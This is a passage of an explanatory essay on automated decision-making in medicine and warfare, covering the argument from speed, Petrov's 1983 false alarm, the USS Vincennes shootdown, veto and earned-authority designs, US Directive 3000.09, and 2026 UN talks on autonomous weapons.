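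Some decisions also have to be made faster than any person can make them. A missile flying at 300 metres a second, first seen 20 kilometres from a ship, arrives in a little over a minute. A crew can perhaps approve one interception in that time, but not thirty. The EU already applies this reasoning to road safety, and has required automatic emergency braking in all new cars since 2024.

The case for letting a machine decide is very convincing for defibrillators and automatic brakes, because makers can count thousands of outcomes and a needless shock or stop rarely kills anyone. The case is weaker where there is less evidence. The claim that a machine errs a third as often as a doctor needs support from a large, representative test, and it must account for faults that affect every copy at once.

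The argument from speed also needs care in war, because people have partly chosen the speed. A crew has one minute to decide because somebody built a fast missile. If each side automates its decisions to keep up with the other, both can truthfully say that people are now too slow, but both would have been safer if neither had started. Governments can negotiate with each other to avoid this, an option doctors don't have when a blocked artery limits their time.

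### Petrov's five missiles

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty at the warning centre, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He told them it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles. He also didn't fully trust the new system, and the ground radars showed nothing. He was right. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had set off the alarm.

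Petrov's case, often cited as proof that a human must stay in control of nuclear weapons, shows that a person can catch a machine's error when the stakes are extremely high. It doesn't show how often people would. The formula that Littlewood and Strigini used for a maker's past successes, (n + 1)/(n + 2), gives a two-in-three chance of another success after one success in one attempt. That estimate is too high, since the story became famous only because it ended well.

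What Petrov prevented is also uncertain. He didn't control any missiles, and his superiors might have waited for radar confirmation whatever he told them. He later said he thought other officers on the rota would have reported the alarm as real. If so, having an officer assess the alarm was a safeguard only because Petrov was on duty.

In an American case, by contrast, people made the irreversible decision wrongly even though they had the correct data. In July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The crew, who were fighting small boats at the time, mistook the airliner for an attacking fighter. Some of them reported that it was descending towards the ship, although the ship's computer system had correctly recorded it as climbing.

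Two cases are too few to give an error rate, but their circumstances are instructive. Petrov had a second source of information in the radars, and he knew what a sensible attack would look like, which the satellites couldn't take into account. He could also wait, since the radars would have picked up real missiles within minutes, whereas the Vincennes crew believed they had almost no time. Petrov's success is therefore better evidence for keeping options open while information arrives than for human judgement being superior in general.

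### Vetoes, limits and earned authority

One compromise between having a person approve every action and letting a machine act alone is to give the person a veto but no override. She can stop an action that the machine proposes, but she can't carry out one that it has refused. An irreversible action then happens only if both approve it.

Suppose the software misses 1% of bleeds and the doctor misses 3%. If their errors were independent, both would miss only 3 bleeds in 10,000. But suppose the software also wrongly reports a bleed in 5% of patients who have a clot, and the doctor does so in 2%. Because either can block the drug, about 6.9% of the patients who need it would not get it. Requiring both to agree therefore prevents some fatal injections but leaves more strokes untreated.

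This design therefore suits decisions where wrongly refusing is clearly safer than wrongly going ahead, such as withdrawing life support or launching a missile at a city. For the stroke drug, the two mistakes are closer in harm, and a hospital would probably want a tie-breaker, such as a second doctor. The design would be bad for emergency braking, because a driver's hesitation would stop the car from saving someone.

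A veto that no one can override also gives the machine real power. If it blocked treatment because of a smudge on a scan, a doctor who could see that the smudge came from a loose hearing aid would still be unable to treat her patient. A government might object even more strongly to a weapon that can refuse a lawful order. Anyone who cares most about political control will want to restore the override and keep a record of who used it and why.

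Another compromise moves the human decision earlier. A hospital committee could let the software order the drug for adults with a sharp scan, symptoms that began less than three hours ago, and no radiologist available within twenty minutes. The committee has the test results and time to argue, so its members can fairly be held responsible for the choice, more so than a doctor with two minutes to press a button.

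The committee can't foresee every patient, however, and a limit that was safe when it was set may become unsafe after a scanner update. The permission should expire unless someone renews it, and the software should pass any case outside the limits to a person. If the limits are so wide that nearly every patient falls inside them, the committee has effectively handed the decision to the software.

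A hospital can also give the software more authority as it builds a measured record. The software might begin by running silently, then advise, then hold a veto, and only later act alone on a narrow group of patients. If the hospital's radiologists miss 2% of bleeds, the software would need to catch about 150 in a row before the hospital could be 95% confident that it does better than they do. With 110 bleeds a year, that would take about 16 months. Ten such hospitals pooling their results could do it in under two months. Authority should be reduced just as readily, as it was when California took Waymo off freeways but let it keep driving on city streets.

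This is the most attractive compromise for decisions that come up often. It offers almost nothing for the use of nuclear weapons, because no one can build up a record of real decisions there. A system can be tested in exercises, but no certifier could know whether a real crisis would resemble them.

### What governments have agreed

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a human in the loop, although this is a common belief. The Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, points out that the directive doesn't explain what an appropriate level is. The think tank CNAS (2023) notes that the phrase is unchanged from the earlier version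 and has been central to the American position at the UN.

Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if it can select and engage targets by itself once someone has activated it, even if an operator can still stop it. It is semi-autonomous if it engages only targets that an operator has selected. The difference can be small. An operator who sends a missile against a particular column of tanks has selected the target, but an operator who sends it to find any tank of a given model has not, because a type of target doesn't count as a specific group. In the second case, the machine chooses the target within limits the operator set in advance.

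Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before use in the field. Among other things, the officials must verify that:

- the weapon finishes its attack within the time and area that its commander intended, and otherwise stops or asks an operator
- the maker has planned, and later carried out, realistic tests that include an enemy's countermeasures
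- operators can understand the controls and know the system's limits
- engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it misbehaves
- lawyers have reviewed it

A weapon needs a new review after a substantial change, for example to its algorithms or intended targets. The Department of Defense also wants technology that the relevant staff can audit and explain. The directive therefore covers both transparency and testing, but like the AI Act it sets no acceptable failure rate. It refers to reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission, and assigns a senior official to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

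Some weapons are exempt from the senior review. The most important exemption covers supervised systems that defend ships, vehicles and bases against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one by one. These systems may select equipment as targets, but not people. The exemption is based on the argument from speed but is kept narrow, since shooting down a missile by mistake usually kills nobody. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need, which is a broader gap.

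The directive also binds only one department. The Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* objects that the directive doesn't apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad, or to police and border forces. Congress may add its own rules. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate panel approved some in 2026.

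*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes plans for a new headquarters to bring together the military's scattered drone programmes, with initial capability due by 1 October 2027. Many of those drones will have remote pilots and won't count as autonomous. Officials working to that deadline will want quick approvals for those that are autonomous, and they could use the waiver to get them.

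Governments have agreed most easily on nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, meeting in Peru, affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use them. The statement isn't a treaty and includes no means of checking compliance. It also doesn't cover the warnings that inform the decision, which is where the dangerous error occurred in 1983. A president who ordered a launch after six minutes, relying entirely on an AI system's warning of an attack, would still have kept human control over the decision. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France made a wider commitment, to keep people involved in the actions that inform a nuclear decision as well as those that carry it out.

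Talks on other weapons have moved slowly. In November 2026 the 128 countries in the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers, met in Geneva to review it. Many wanted to start negotiating a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that opposition from powers including the United States and Russia prevented this, because the convention works by consensus. On 21 November the conference instead gave a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument. Countries will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding.

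The United States prefers voluntary norms, and Russia maintains that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons. Most participating governments replied that those laws were not written with automated targeting in mind. The size of the majority for a treaty is less clear. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counts all 98 as supporters, but JURIST describes the same 98 as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one.

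Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the result a significant step forward after more than ten years of discussion. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted it and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control". That phrase is no easier to test than the American "appropriate levels of human judgment", though it sounds stricter. An operator who approves a target every ten seconds might satisfy either. The experts could make their draft much more useful by requiring states to measure how often operators under realistic time pressure stop a wrong attack, before relying on those operators as a safeguard.
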